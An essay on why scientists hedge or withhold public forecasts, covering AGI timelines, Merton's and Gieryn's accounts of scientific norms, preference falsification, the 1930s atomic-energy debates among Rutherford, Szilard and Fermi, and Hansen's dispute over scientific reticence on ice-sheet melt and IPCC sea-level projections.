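# What Experts Say in Public About When Transformative Technology Will Arrive

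## What experts say about the future, and what holds them back

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will exist. A careful timeline gives probabilities over years, such as a one in four chance by 2040 and an even chance by 2070, rather than a single date. Reporters, officials and investors ask scientists for timelines because they have decisions to make before the technology arrives. A scientist's public answer depends on what the scientist believes, but also on who is listening, what colleagues think a scientist may properly assert, and what the scientist stands to gain or lose by answering. Public answers can therefore be a poor guide to expert belief, and it is hard to measure how poor because nobody can observe belief directly.

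Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has been asked several times when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In *Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell* of *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with prominent people in the field, the writer Martin Ford asked him for a prediction. Russell, who had described AGI as a general-purpose intelligence much like our own, declined. He said it still required conceptual breakthroughs, such as a way for machines to turn written language into knowledge they can reason with. These "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so he saw nothing to extrapolate. When Ford asked whether AGI would arrive in Russell's lifetime, Russell replied that, when pressed, he would sometimes say in his children's lifetime. He admitted that this was a hedge, because medicine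 might extend those lifetimes considerably.

Earlier in the same conversation, Ford had asked about self-driving cars, and Russell did give an estimate in years. He thought we would be lucky to have them within five years and that it could well take longer. He had evidence to reason from: test cars in California still needed a human to step in as often as once a mile, Waymo's cars had a better record, and rain and roadworks at night remained very hard. Russell was willing to forecast, but he objected to dating an event when he couldn't measure the rate of progress towards it.

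It is easy to run together four things that Russell, or anyone in his position, might produce:

- a private estimate, which is what the person would bet on or plan around with nobody watching;
- an anonymous answer to a survey, or to an interviewer who promises to withhold the name;
- a statement under the person's own name, in an interview, a talk or a hearing;
- a published claim, with evidence and methods that other specialists have reviewed.

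Russell said "in my children's lifetime" under his own name. Ford also asked every interviewee for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing, and he let them answer anonymously. The Verge reported that 18 of the 23 answered, with an average of 2099, and that only two let Ford print their names: Ray Kurzweil of Google, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. These were the two most extreme answers, 171 years apart, so a reader who saw only the signed forecasts would have learned nothing about the sixteen in between. Kurzweil and Brooks did not think much of each other's forecasts. In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks calls the 2029 forecast "nonsense" and says he expects machines as smart as a mouse by then.

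Anonymity brings an expert's answer closer to their private estimate, but the two can still differ. Ford knew who had given each answer, and a person may give a number to satisfy a persistent interviewer without being willing to bet on it. Ford also chose the interviewees himself, in a way he calls subjective, so the average describes a few eminent people and not the whole field.

### The published-evidence norm

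Russell's refusal rests on what we can call the published-evidence norm, an expectation shared by many scientists that someone speaking as a scientist should assert only what published work can support. A forecast about an unprecedented technology can hardly ever meet this norm. Nobody can run the experiment, and there is either no base rate (the frequency with which comparable things happened in the past) or several candidates with no agreed way to choose among them. Few journals would take a paper whose main result was its author's hunch about a year. Journals do publish surveys of experts and expert elicitations (structured procedures for obtaining probabilities from experts), but the finding in those papers is what the experts answered, which reviewers can check without deciding whether any of the answers is right.

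The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the values behind this expectation in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He wrote that the goal of science is to extend "certified knowledge", meaning empirically confirmed and logically consistent statements of regularities, and added in passing that such statements are, in effect, predictions. Scientists in Merton's sense therefore predict all the time, but they predict from regularities, such as the temperature at which water boils at a given pressure, and the first arrival of a new kind of machine is not a regularity.

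Merton set four norms around this goal. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement for a time and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. What he called communism requires them to share their findings with everyone. His example of someone who broke this norm is Henry Cavendish, whom later writers admired for his genius but thought rather selfish for keeping important discoveries to himself. Together, these two norms suggest that scientists ought to publish their results but wait before sharing a hunch. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and BITSS's *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos* connects this with the peer review that most journals require before publication. The fourth norm, disinterestedness, is more relevant to bold claims than to silence.

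Merton thought that colleagues enforce these norms through sanctions, and that scientists also absorb them as a kind of professional conscience. Intimidation may therefore be only part of why experts hold back. A researcher who has absorbed the norm will decline to guess even when nobody would punish the guess, and may be comfortable with that.

Suspended judgement should apply to distant dates as well as near ones, though. An expert who says "not for a century" is also making a forecast, and needs as much evidence for it as one who says "within ten years". People can easily miss this because refusing to name a date sounds much like saying "not soon".

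*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an example of the norm. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted that AI models that learn like humans and become superhuman would arrive in "five to twenty" years. He had also said that the field was back in an age of research, which the post takes as an admission that nobody yet knows how to build such models. The post therefore demands evidence for his prediction. Sutskever owes an answer if he was reporting a finding, but the demand seems too strong if he was giving his best guess, since people can have reasonable probabilities about inventions they don't yet know how to build. Listeners cannot always tell which of the two a famous scientist is doing.

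A related rule, that scientists should speak only within their expertise, is harder to trace. It is not among Merton's four norms. *Norms of Science* (2022), from the European Network for Academic Integrity (ENAI), includes "specialism" in a longer list, but its inclusion there doesn't show how strictly scientists follow it. The arrival date of AGI depends on algorithms, chips, investment and politics, and no discipline covers all of these, so the rule, taken literally, would allow nobody to predict it.

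In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Thomas Gieryn (1983) examined what scientists gain by describing science in a certain way, more than what they value. He calls it boundary-work when scientists publicly attribute selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from an activity they want to exclude. They do this to extend their authority into fields that others claim, to shut out rivals, or to protect their autonomy. The characteristics they choose vary with the opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was empirical and useful when he was arguing against the Church, and that it was pure and theoretical when he was competing with engineers.

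Gieryn's account of phrenology comes closest to the problem of timelines. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe claimed to judge people's mental faculties from the shape of their skulls, which he estimated by touch. His critic William Hamilton dismissed this as "a science of proportion without a determinate standard", and challenged Combe to find one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of Logic. He also failed to get a phrenological section into the British Association for the Advancement of Science. A date for AGI is also an estimate without an agreed scale, and a scientist who offers one risks being dismissed as unscientific, as Combe was.

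Phrenology was false, so the episode is not evidence that claims outside the boundary are usually right. Gieryn does not accuse the anatomists of bad faith either. He adds to Merton's account that the boundary can move with the interests of the people drawing it. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from technology when it argued against government controls on scientific communication, but stressed how much basic research contributes to technology when it argued for funding. Scientists making forecasts might similarly promise applications to funders and become vague about dates in front of regulators, but this is a guess, and none of Gieryn's three cases tests it.

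### Four reasons for saying nothing

A scientist who won't say when a technology will arrive may not have an estimate. Many people work on a technology for years without forming a view on when it will be finished.

Others have a view but consider it too uncertain to be useful. An expert whose range runs from ten years to two hundred may doubt that stating it will help anyone, or that a newspaper will print the whole range. Russell's case gives some support to the second doubt. When Danny Fortson interviewed him for The Times of London, Russell again said "in my kid's lifetime", and Fortson told readers this meant the next 70 or 80 years, a figure he appears to have worked out himself. Fortson did report Russell's admission that he was probably wrong.

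Fear for their reputations also holds experts back. Ford suspected this among his interviewees, telling The Verge that those who chose shorter time frames were "probably concerned about being held to it". He was guessing, and Kurzweil, who gave the shortest estimate of all, put his name to it. Still, sixteen of the eighteen people who gave a number did so anonymously, even though the survey was informal. Experts also risk ridicule by association, and Russell would not give interviews until the newspaper agreed to leave out pictures of the Terminator. Economists have studied a milder response than silence, called reputational herding, in which forecasters move their stated numbers toward the consensus because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong with others. The climate scientist James Hansen called a habit of caution among his own colleagues "scientific reticence".

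Finally, a researcher may leave the matter to someone more senior, or repeat that person's figure if pressed for one. This deference fits poorly with Merton's norm of universalism, which holds that a claim should be judged without regard to the speaker's standing, but it may be sensible if the senior person knows more. If many people defer one after another, they create an information cascade, in which later agreement adds no information.

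These reasons look alike from the outside, and one person may have several at once. Promising experts anonymity should make the reasons somewhat easier to distinguish.

| Reason for silence | What anonymity would probably bring out |
|---|---|
| No view | Still no answer, or a number that shifts when someone rewords the question |
| A view too uncertain to be useful | A very wide range, much the same as the person would give in public |
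| Fear for reputation | A clearer or more unusual estimate than the person will sign |
| Deference to someone senior | The senior person's figure, with few independent reasons for it |

The table leaves out at least one motive. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard AI professor, told Ford that the ethics of AGI was mostly "a distraction" from the ethical problems of existing systems. An expert who holds that view might decline to discuss dates without hiding anything.

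### The pull toward bold claims

Experts can also face pressure to make bold claims. Merton noticed that scientists answer mainly to fellow experts, who can check their work, and that incentives to evade the norms of science develop when the relation to lay people becomes more important. Predictions about AGI often go straight to lay people, such as customers, investors, voters and readers. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, sees such incentives behind the forecasts and warnings of company leaders. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". In his view, even a warning can serve as advertising, because a firm that calls its technology too dangerous for others to operate is also asking everyone to depend on that firm.

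That gives them a motive to exaggerate, but they may still be right. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, weighs the point reasonably well. Leaders of AI companies were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years. They want to promote their work and raise money, and people who expect little from AI seldom end up running an AI company. But they also see the next generation of systems first, and 80,000 Hours judges them to have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. The academics who scoff also have interests, if Gieryn is right about how professions guard their authority. A forecaster's motives are a reason to look for better evidence about the forecast, but they can't replace that evidence.

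### Finding a gap between public and private views

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" to describe how social pressure changes what people say. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one’s private preference", where the private preference is what the person would express without the pressure. Kuran was writing about what people want, whereas a timeline concerns what they believe. He has a separate term, "knowledge falsification", for misrepresenting what one knows, but writers often use "preference falsification" for both.

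The Hindu, in explaining the idea, mentions both people who keep their real thoughts to themselves and people who voice opinions they do not hold. The difference matters for experts. A physicist who privately expects a discovery within ten years and tells a reporter "I'd rather not guess" is reticent. If she says "not in this century", she has falsified her view and misinformed the public.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt a view that they think the others hold. In a department of a hundred researchers, for example, sixty might privately expect AGI within twenty years while each believes that hardly any colleague agrees. None of them would mention it, and everyone would take the silence as confirmation that few expect it. To detect this, an investigator must ask people both what they think and what they think their colleagues think, then compare the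 answers. People also err in the other direction, by overestimating how many others share their opinions. So a researcher who reports that "everyone privately agrees with me" may have discovered pluralistic ignorance or may just be making this more common mistake.

A researcher's silence is not enough to determine whether they secretly expect AGI soon or have no opinion. Suppose that 80 percent of the researchers who secretly expect AGI soon say nothing about it, and that 80 percent of those with no opinion also say nothing. Then a researcher's silence doesn't change the odds between the two possibilities. It would change them only if the two percentages differed, and checking that requires already knowing what the silent researchers think.

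Good evidence of a gap between experts' public and private views would compare the same people answering the same question, with the same definition of the technology and at about the same time, so that only the audience changes. Historians can sometimes do this with letters, diaries and minutes from the period. Actions that take money or effort can also reveal a gap, as when someone calls a technology impossible in public but quietly files a patent on it. With living experts, researchers can compare anonymous answers with signed ones, though if the two groups contain different people, the difference may come from who agreed to sign.

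Social scientists also use list experiments, which are designed to hide even from the investigator who holds a sensitive view. Half the participants, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I expect AGI within ten years". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, about 40 percent of the second half presumably hold the sensitive view, though nobody has had to admit to it. The method needs large samples, and it estimates only the share of a group that holds a view, so it cannot show that a particular scientist says one thing and thinks another.

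Recollection is weaker evidence because people who say years later that they knew all along may remember their earlier views as more accurate than they were. Hearsay is weaker still. In The Daily Telegraph's *Will AI rule the world*, Russell says he knows "some serious, prominent researchers who say we only have five years" before superintelligent machines. The researchers are unnamed, and readers cannot tell how likely they thought this was or whether they had said the same in public.

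## Physicists and atomic energy, 1933 to 1939

The best-known story of experts misjudging a technology comes from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read this in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction that would make atomic power possible. In early 1939 Enrico Fermi called such a reaction a "remote possibility", then said he meant about ten per cent. People who warn about AI still tell the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, is one example. The story may well be true, but parts of it rely on Szilard's memory more than twenty years later, and neither Rutherford nor Fermi seems to have concealed much of what he thought.

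### What Rutherford said

Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but did not know how to release it. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, built a machine that fired protons at lithium. When a proton hit a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released far more energy than the proton had carried.

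Splitting nuclei with protons took far more energy than it released, because nearly all the protons missed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, gives figures from a 1936 lecture by Rutherford. One split nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters used 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ electronvolts for every 1.7 × 10⁷ released, or about six million times as much energy as they got out.

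Rutherford made his remark on 11 September 1933, at the British Association's meeting in Leicester, and reports of it differ. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), an account of the session in Nature signed A. F., called hopes of getting power from turning one element into another "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in the Otago Daily Times, reported Rutherford as claiming that experiments had proved this. In the New York Times version, which Badash and colleagues quote, he made a narrower claim about 1933, which was correct. He called it moonshine to say that we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

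Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, defends Rutherford by arguing that he was discussing Cockcroft and Walton's method, which was about as efficient a way to get power as running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. The Nature account gives this some support, since the warning comes straight after a passage on beams of particles. But the defence may not cover everything he said. The editors of Szilard's memoirs also quote A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, in which Rutherford says of controlling atomic energy on a commercial scale, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". If Eve quoted him correctly, Rutherford was making a forecast with no end date, and it failed. Europhysics News (2011) dates the first electricity from a nuclear reactor to 1951.

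Other scientists mostly agreed with Rutherford at the time. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that he accepted Rutherford's view of the technical limits. Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, was unsure he would succeed but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep trying.

### Whether Rutherford believed it

The historian John Jenkin published an article in 2011 asking whether Rutherford privately took atomic energy more seriously than his "moonshine" remark suggests. According to Backreaction, Jenkin thinks Rutherford was more aware than the quotation makes him look.

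The most striking evidence that Rutherford's private view differed from his public one is a conversation from about 1930. At a Royal Society social event, he privately told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclei might someday matter to the nation's defence. We know of the conversation through Ronald Clark, who published the story in 1961 and said that Hankey had confirmed it. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether Rutherford had a real intuition or was making conversation.

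In a private letter in 1922, however, Rutherford told his friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, that he slept soundly and that Smithells should not be alarmed about atoms disintegrating, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet".

Rutherford also expressed his hopes and fears about atomic energy in public. In 1916 he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release it until people could live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* contrasts this fear with his moonshine remark. In 1936 he said in a lecture that neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. There is therefore little evidence that his public and private views differed greatly. Badash and colleagues think that wild speculation in the press irritated him, which may have made him sound surer in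 1933 than he was.

### Szilard's idea and his secret patent

Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, says that he was pondering Rutherford's remark when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row in London. As he crossed, he imagined an element whose nucleus would split when it absorbed one neutron and release two. Each of those could split another nucleus, and so on. Edward Teller, a friend and fellow Hungarian physicist, explained in an interview for Web of Stories that doubling at each step gives about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge, and the reaction would supply its own neutrons, so Rutherford's objection to accelerators would no longer apply.

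The traffic light story comes from tapes that Szilard's wife recorded in about 1960. Badash and colleagues describe a visit to Rutherford that Szilard left out. Szilard proposed a chain reaction that used charged particles rather than neutrons, which exasperated Rutherford, who knew how rarely charged particles hit a nucleus. Szilard told Teller that he had been thrown out of the office. Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned his thoughts to neutrons. If so, the idea came less suddenly than he remembered.

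Szilard filed his first atomic energy patent application on 12 March 1934. He assigned the patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty because this was the only way to keep it secret, and it remained unpublished until 1949. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard warned the government of a small but real chance of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

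Szilard had the right principle but the wrong materials. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because someone had published a wrong mass for helium. Weart says that leading British physicists thought his schemes unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. After experiments ruled out indium as well, even Szilard gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

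That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had undergone fission, splitting in two and releasing about 200 million electronvolts. Almost nobody had expected this. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty on the 26th to keep his patent alive.

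### Ten per cent

A chain reaction was still possible only if fission released spare neutrons, and Teller recalled that at the end of January nobody knew whether it did. Szilard, by then in New York, thought it very likely. He asked Rabi to tell Fermi, who had recently come from Italy to Columbia, that they should keep the matter secret from the Germans.

Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

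Badash and colleagues date the "Nuts!" remark to around 1 February 1939. A letter that Szilard sent to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February confirms that he was already worried about neutrons, bombs and publication. We depend on Szilard's memory two decades later for the dialogue, including the ten per cent, and by then he knew what had happened. Even in his account, Fermi's ten per cent concerned neutrons and a chain reaction, not the probability of a bomb or of anyone dying.

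Fermi did not deny in public that a chain reaction was possible. Weart found a news release of 24 February in which a science writer quoted him as saying that it was certainly possible, though Fermi preferred to play down talk of dramatic explosions. His public and private statements differed mostly in precision, because he gave a number only when a colleague pressed him.

### Two ways to be conservative

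Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction until someone had shown it, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

Szilard is our only source for this, but Fermi's position is easy to defend. Predictions of useful atomic energy had been failing for decades, and Szilard's own candidates for a chain reaction, beryllium and indium, had failed too. Fermi had also seen a result announced too early. His group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and seemed to have made elements heavier than any in nature. He thought it was too soon to say so, but the Italian press announced it anyway. By 1939 it was clear that much of the evidence had come from fragments of split uranium.

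Besides, an experiment could answer the question within weeks. Once they had the equipment, Szilard and Walter Zinn needed only one afternoon, on 3 March, to see the neutrons. Fermi found them by a different method. A scientist who waits a month for a decisive test loses little and avoids raising an alarm that may be false.

Fermi also took the possibility seriously. He explained it to Navy officers that March and later led the team that ran the first reactor in December 1942. Anderson, who was on the team, remarked that Fermi built the chain reaction Szilard had invented eight years earlier. Fermi's doubts about a bomb were also sound for the kind physicists then imagined, which was made of tons of natural uranium. Hardly anyone had yet considered separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb.

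This defence leaves out that some precautions are useless after the proof. For example, nobody can make a result secret again once a laboratory has published it.

### What Rabi's reply settles

Rabi did not dispute Fermi's estimate. He said that if a doctor told him he had pneumonia and a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

By his reasoning, a precaution is worth taking when p × L > C, where p is the probability of the loss it would prevent, L is the size of that loss, and C is the harm the precaution does. If p is 0.1, the precaution is justified when the loss is more than ten times that harm. A German atomic bomb would surely have been far more than ten times as bad as the lost credit and slower work physicists would have suffered from delaying some papers.

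This argument is slightly too simple, because secrecy might fail and a chain reaction might never lead to a German bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain reaction would lead to such a bomb one time in ten, and that secrecy would prevent it one time in five. With a one-in-ten chance of a chain reaction, the probability that secrecy averts the loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the loss must be more than 500 times as large as the harm secrecy does. The loss from a war might well be that large too, but Fermi could have accepted Rabi's logic and still thought secrecy pointless.

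However terrible a bomb would be, that does not make a chain reaction any more likely. If Fermi's estimate was right, someone who announced in February that uranium would sustain one had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. Fermi could consistently have taken every precaution Szilard wanted and still refused to make that announcement. Saying "about one chance in ten" from the start would have served his listeners better than "remote", because someone who takes "remote" to mean one in a thousand will reject precautions that are well worth taking at one in ten.

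The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the consequences of being wrong matter when deciding what to assert, as well as how to act. Scientists never have complete proof, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and they should require more when an error would do more harm. For example, we want stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

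By this standard, a flat assertion needs more evidence when the stakes are high. The statement "we are not likely ever to be able to do so" therefore needed strong support, since governments that believed it might stop paying attention. Rutherford's evidence was decisive about accelerators but had little bearing on reactions that nobody had discovered. Rudner's argument doesn't favour bold predictions either, because false alarms also do harm and high stakes are not evidence that a prediction is true.

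One reply to Rudner is that scientists can state a probability and leave others to weigh the consequences, as Fermi did for Rabi. But scientists must still decide whether the probability itself is good enough to state, and a figure like Fermi's ten per cent has almost no support under the published-evidence norm.

### Keeping results secret

Szilard was asking Fermi to withhold results, which is different from being reluctant to make forecasts. Fermi was cautious in his predictions but thought that publication was basic to scientific morality. Szilard expected more from chain reactions than almost anyone, and wanted to share the experimental findings with only a few trusted laboratories.

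Einstein was reported in 1934 as calling efforts to release atomic energy fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote as knowledge advanced. Badash and colleagues conclude that only Szilard seems to have seriously considered a chain reaction before fission was discovered. He kept the idea secret because he feared the weapon it could lead to, so anyone who collected physicists' public statements in 1937 would have missed his view.

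In March 1939 Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, but Joliot's group in Paris published its own discovery of the neutrons, and the Columbia group soon published too. In April the Paris group estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. At a meeting in Washington that month, Bohr and other physicists speculated freely about how much of the landscape a uranium explosion might destroy, and newspapers reported the discussion.

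Szilard had more success the next year. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs so few that it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but kept it secret at the request of George Pegram, a senior colleague. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

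## Climate scientists and the melting of the ice sheets

In 1939 Szilard learned from an afternoon's experiment that uranium gave off neutrons, but no experiment can show so quickly how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will melt. If they melt very fast, we may learn it too late to prevent much of the damage. West Antarctica alone could raise sea level by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. Scientists disagree about how much of that rise could happen by 2100, and about whether the experts have been telling the public what they expect.

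James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, believed that scientists were too reticent in public about the threat of rising seas. He argued this in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), a short paper that begins with a court case in which car makers were suing California's air regulator. Hansen had asserted that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse-gas emissions kept growing. The car makers' lawyer got him to concede that he was not a glaciologist, then challenged him to name one glaciologist who agreed with him in public.

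Hansen couldn't, at least not on the spot. This dismayed him, because in conversations and e-mails the relevant scientists had seemed deeply concerned about what unchecked warming would do to the ice.

That concern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lawyer had asked about a specific claim, that a rise of more than a metre was likely. A glaciologist who put the chance at one in ten could be deeply worried and still disagree with that claim. Hansen quotes only one private remark about the ice, and he neither dates it nor names the field glaciologist who made it. The glaciologist said of a moulin (a shaft that carries meltwater down through the ice) in Greenland that "the whole damned ice sheet is going to go down that hole!" Hansen himself wrote that he could not see how to prove that scientists were being reticent about ice sheets, and he conceded the point to the car makers.

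Hansen had better evidence of scientists' reticence from an earlier dispute over whether greenhouse warming had begun. In June 1988 he told the US Senate that greenhouse gases were already affecting the climate. The next year the journalist Richard Kerr reported on a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most people at the meeting would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. *Scientific Reticence* (Hansen 2017) reports that another said it bothered "a lot of us" that a scientist was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

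The first remark is only a guess about colleagues, since nobody held the ballot. The second is unusually good evidence, because it is an admission that someone in the group made at the time. Together they make it likely that some climate scientists in 1989 privately accepted more than they would tell a politician.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the cautious scientists behaved well. In *When it's right to be reticent* (2007), written for Nature, he grants that Hansen was almost certainly right about the warming but says he "could just as easily have been wrong", because the science could not yet support him. "Just as easily" seems too strong if most of the room would have voted with him. Ball is more convincing when he argues that scientists should be cautious when they speak for the scientific community but voice their intuitions freely as individuals. He also unfairly accuses Hansen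 of asking the community to speak without caveats. Hansen had proposed that the National Academy of Sciences write a plain-language report with appropriate caveats.

### The John Mercer effect

Hansen thought scientists had learned to be quiet from what happened to John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and floating shelves of ice around its edge hold it back. In 1978 Mercer argued in Nature that warming above a critical level would remove the shelves and that the ice behind them would follow. Climate Code Red (2017), a campaigning blog, quotes him as writing that rapid deglaciation of West Antarctica might be "in progress" within about 50 years, and that most of the ice could then go within a century.

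Mercer's 1978 forecast was conditional and concerned when a process might start. Ball, summarising it three decades later, wrote that Mercer had suggested the sea could surge by more than five metres within 50 years, which is a much bolder claim. Fifty years from 1978 is 2028, so we can nearly judge the original forecast. Mercer's mechanism has held up on a small scale. When the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed in 2002, the glaciers behind it sped up. RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, describes a nearly continuous stream of evidence that West Antarctica is in serious trouble, and perhaps already at the beginning of the collapse Mercer foresaw. It adds that we can't tell what will happen next from a record of change so far.

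Hansen noticed that colleagues treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and that people who preached caution seemed to do better at winning research money. His main example is his own experience. In 1981 he and six co-authors published a paper in Science that predicted the 1980s would probably be the warmest decade on record and that warming would emerge from natural variability in the 1990s. Both predictions came true. The Department of Energy, which had taken over funding such research, broke a promise to continue his grant of $230,000 a year, and its managers cited published criticisms of the paper.

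The episode is consistent with Hansen's suspicion, but officials may simply have read the criticisms and believed them. Comparing many bold and cautious grant applications would test the idea, but Hansen offers no such comparison. Some of his critics suspected the opposite incentive. S. I. Rasool wrote in 1983 that some scientists felt compelled to emphasise the worst case to get the attention of those "who control the funding".

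Journals can also hold authors to the norm. Hansen (2016), in *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, describes sending a paper with two favourable reviews to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, where an anonymous board member wanted its "normative" statements removed, including the word "dangerous". Hansen withdrew the paper and published it elsewhere, a year late. The word was a problem again when he submitted a longer paper on ice melt to another journal, and he agreed to change the title's claim that two degrees of warming "is" dangerous to "could be" dangerous. He complained that anyone could conclude that it "could be" dangerous with little or no research.

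He is right about that, but the editors had a case too. "Dangerous" combines an estimate of what will happen with a judgement about how much risk people should accept, which raises the problem of inductive risk. Hansen could have avoided the argument by giving a probability for each amount of sea level rise.

The reception of that paper also counts against Hansen's broader claim. A leading science reporter decided not to cover it because five of the six experts he consulted advised him not to. He wasn't going to print their names, but those five still didn't voice agreement with Hansen. By 2017 Hansen himself was not convinced that reticence was the whole explanation.

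### The ice that the IPCC left out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to assess the published research for governments, and so institutionalizes the published-evidence norm. IPCC (2007) projected that sea level in the last decade of this century would be 18 to 38 cm above its 1980–1999 level in the lowest scenario and 26 to 59 cm above it in the highest. These ranges showed how much the models' results differed. The IPCC said it could not assess the likelihood of the ranges as it had for temperature.

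The heading of the summary's table described the figures as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts, which the authors thought they could calculate reasonably well. It also loses ice when its glaciers slide faster into the sea, and the authors assumed that this would continue at the recently observed rate. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes the passage in which they wrote that larger values "cannot be excluded". They added that they understood these effects too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

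Many people quoted the numbers without noticing the heading. The previous report, in 2001, gave a top figure of 88 cm, and RealClimate (2007) corrected articles claiming that the IPCC had cut it to 59 cm, or even 43 cm.

The 2001 IPCC report treated West Antarctica as stable until 2100, but still gave a highly uncertain upper figure for its collapse in the longer term. Satellites then showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. Oddly, the 2007 report gave no figure for West Antarctica, although scientists knew more by then.

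O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the people involved and analysed IPCC documents to find out why. They concluded that the main cause was the new data, which had discredited the models without providing a replacement. They also blamed the way the IPCC chose its authors and divided the work among chapters. In extracts that Curry (2012) reprints in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, they point out that other writing teams had coped with disagreement. The team covering climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) published the full, wide range of estimates, and another IPCC working group gave a range for what both ice sheets might contribute in the long term and stated its confidence in that range.

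The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. O'Reilly and her colleagues concede that the authors may have been right not to force a consensus, but suggest that the authors could have published the competing numbers and admitted the disagreement.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticizes the IPCC, agrees with a surprising amount of this. She finds no "shenanigans" by the scientists. She thinks the 2001 authors were overconfident and the 2007 authors failed to explain what had changed. She too would have published the full range of plausible scenarios, including back-of-the-envelope ones.

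*Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, lists four options that the 2007 authors had. They could have used the faulty models and explained the faults, collected several rough estimates and discussed how credible each one was, or presented their total as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, adding up what they could calculate and holding the rest constant. Some rough estimates were already circulating but had not yet passed peer review.

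Several of the authors told interviewers that this was the best judgement available at the time. One of them, the glaciologist Richard Alley, had openly told Kerr that lots of people wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in". Almost as soon as the report came out, he got some support from new findings that a glacier in Greenland had slowed down again after speeding up. Hansen replied that the slowdown proved no more than a cold snap does about global warming.

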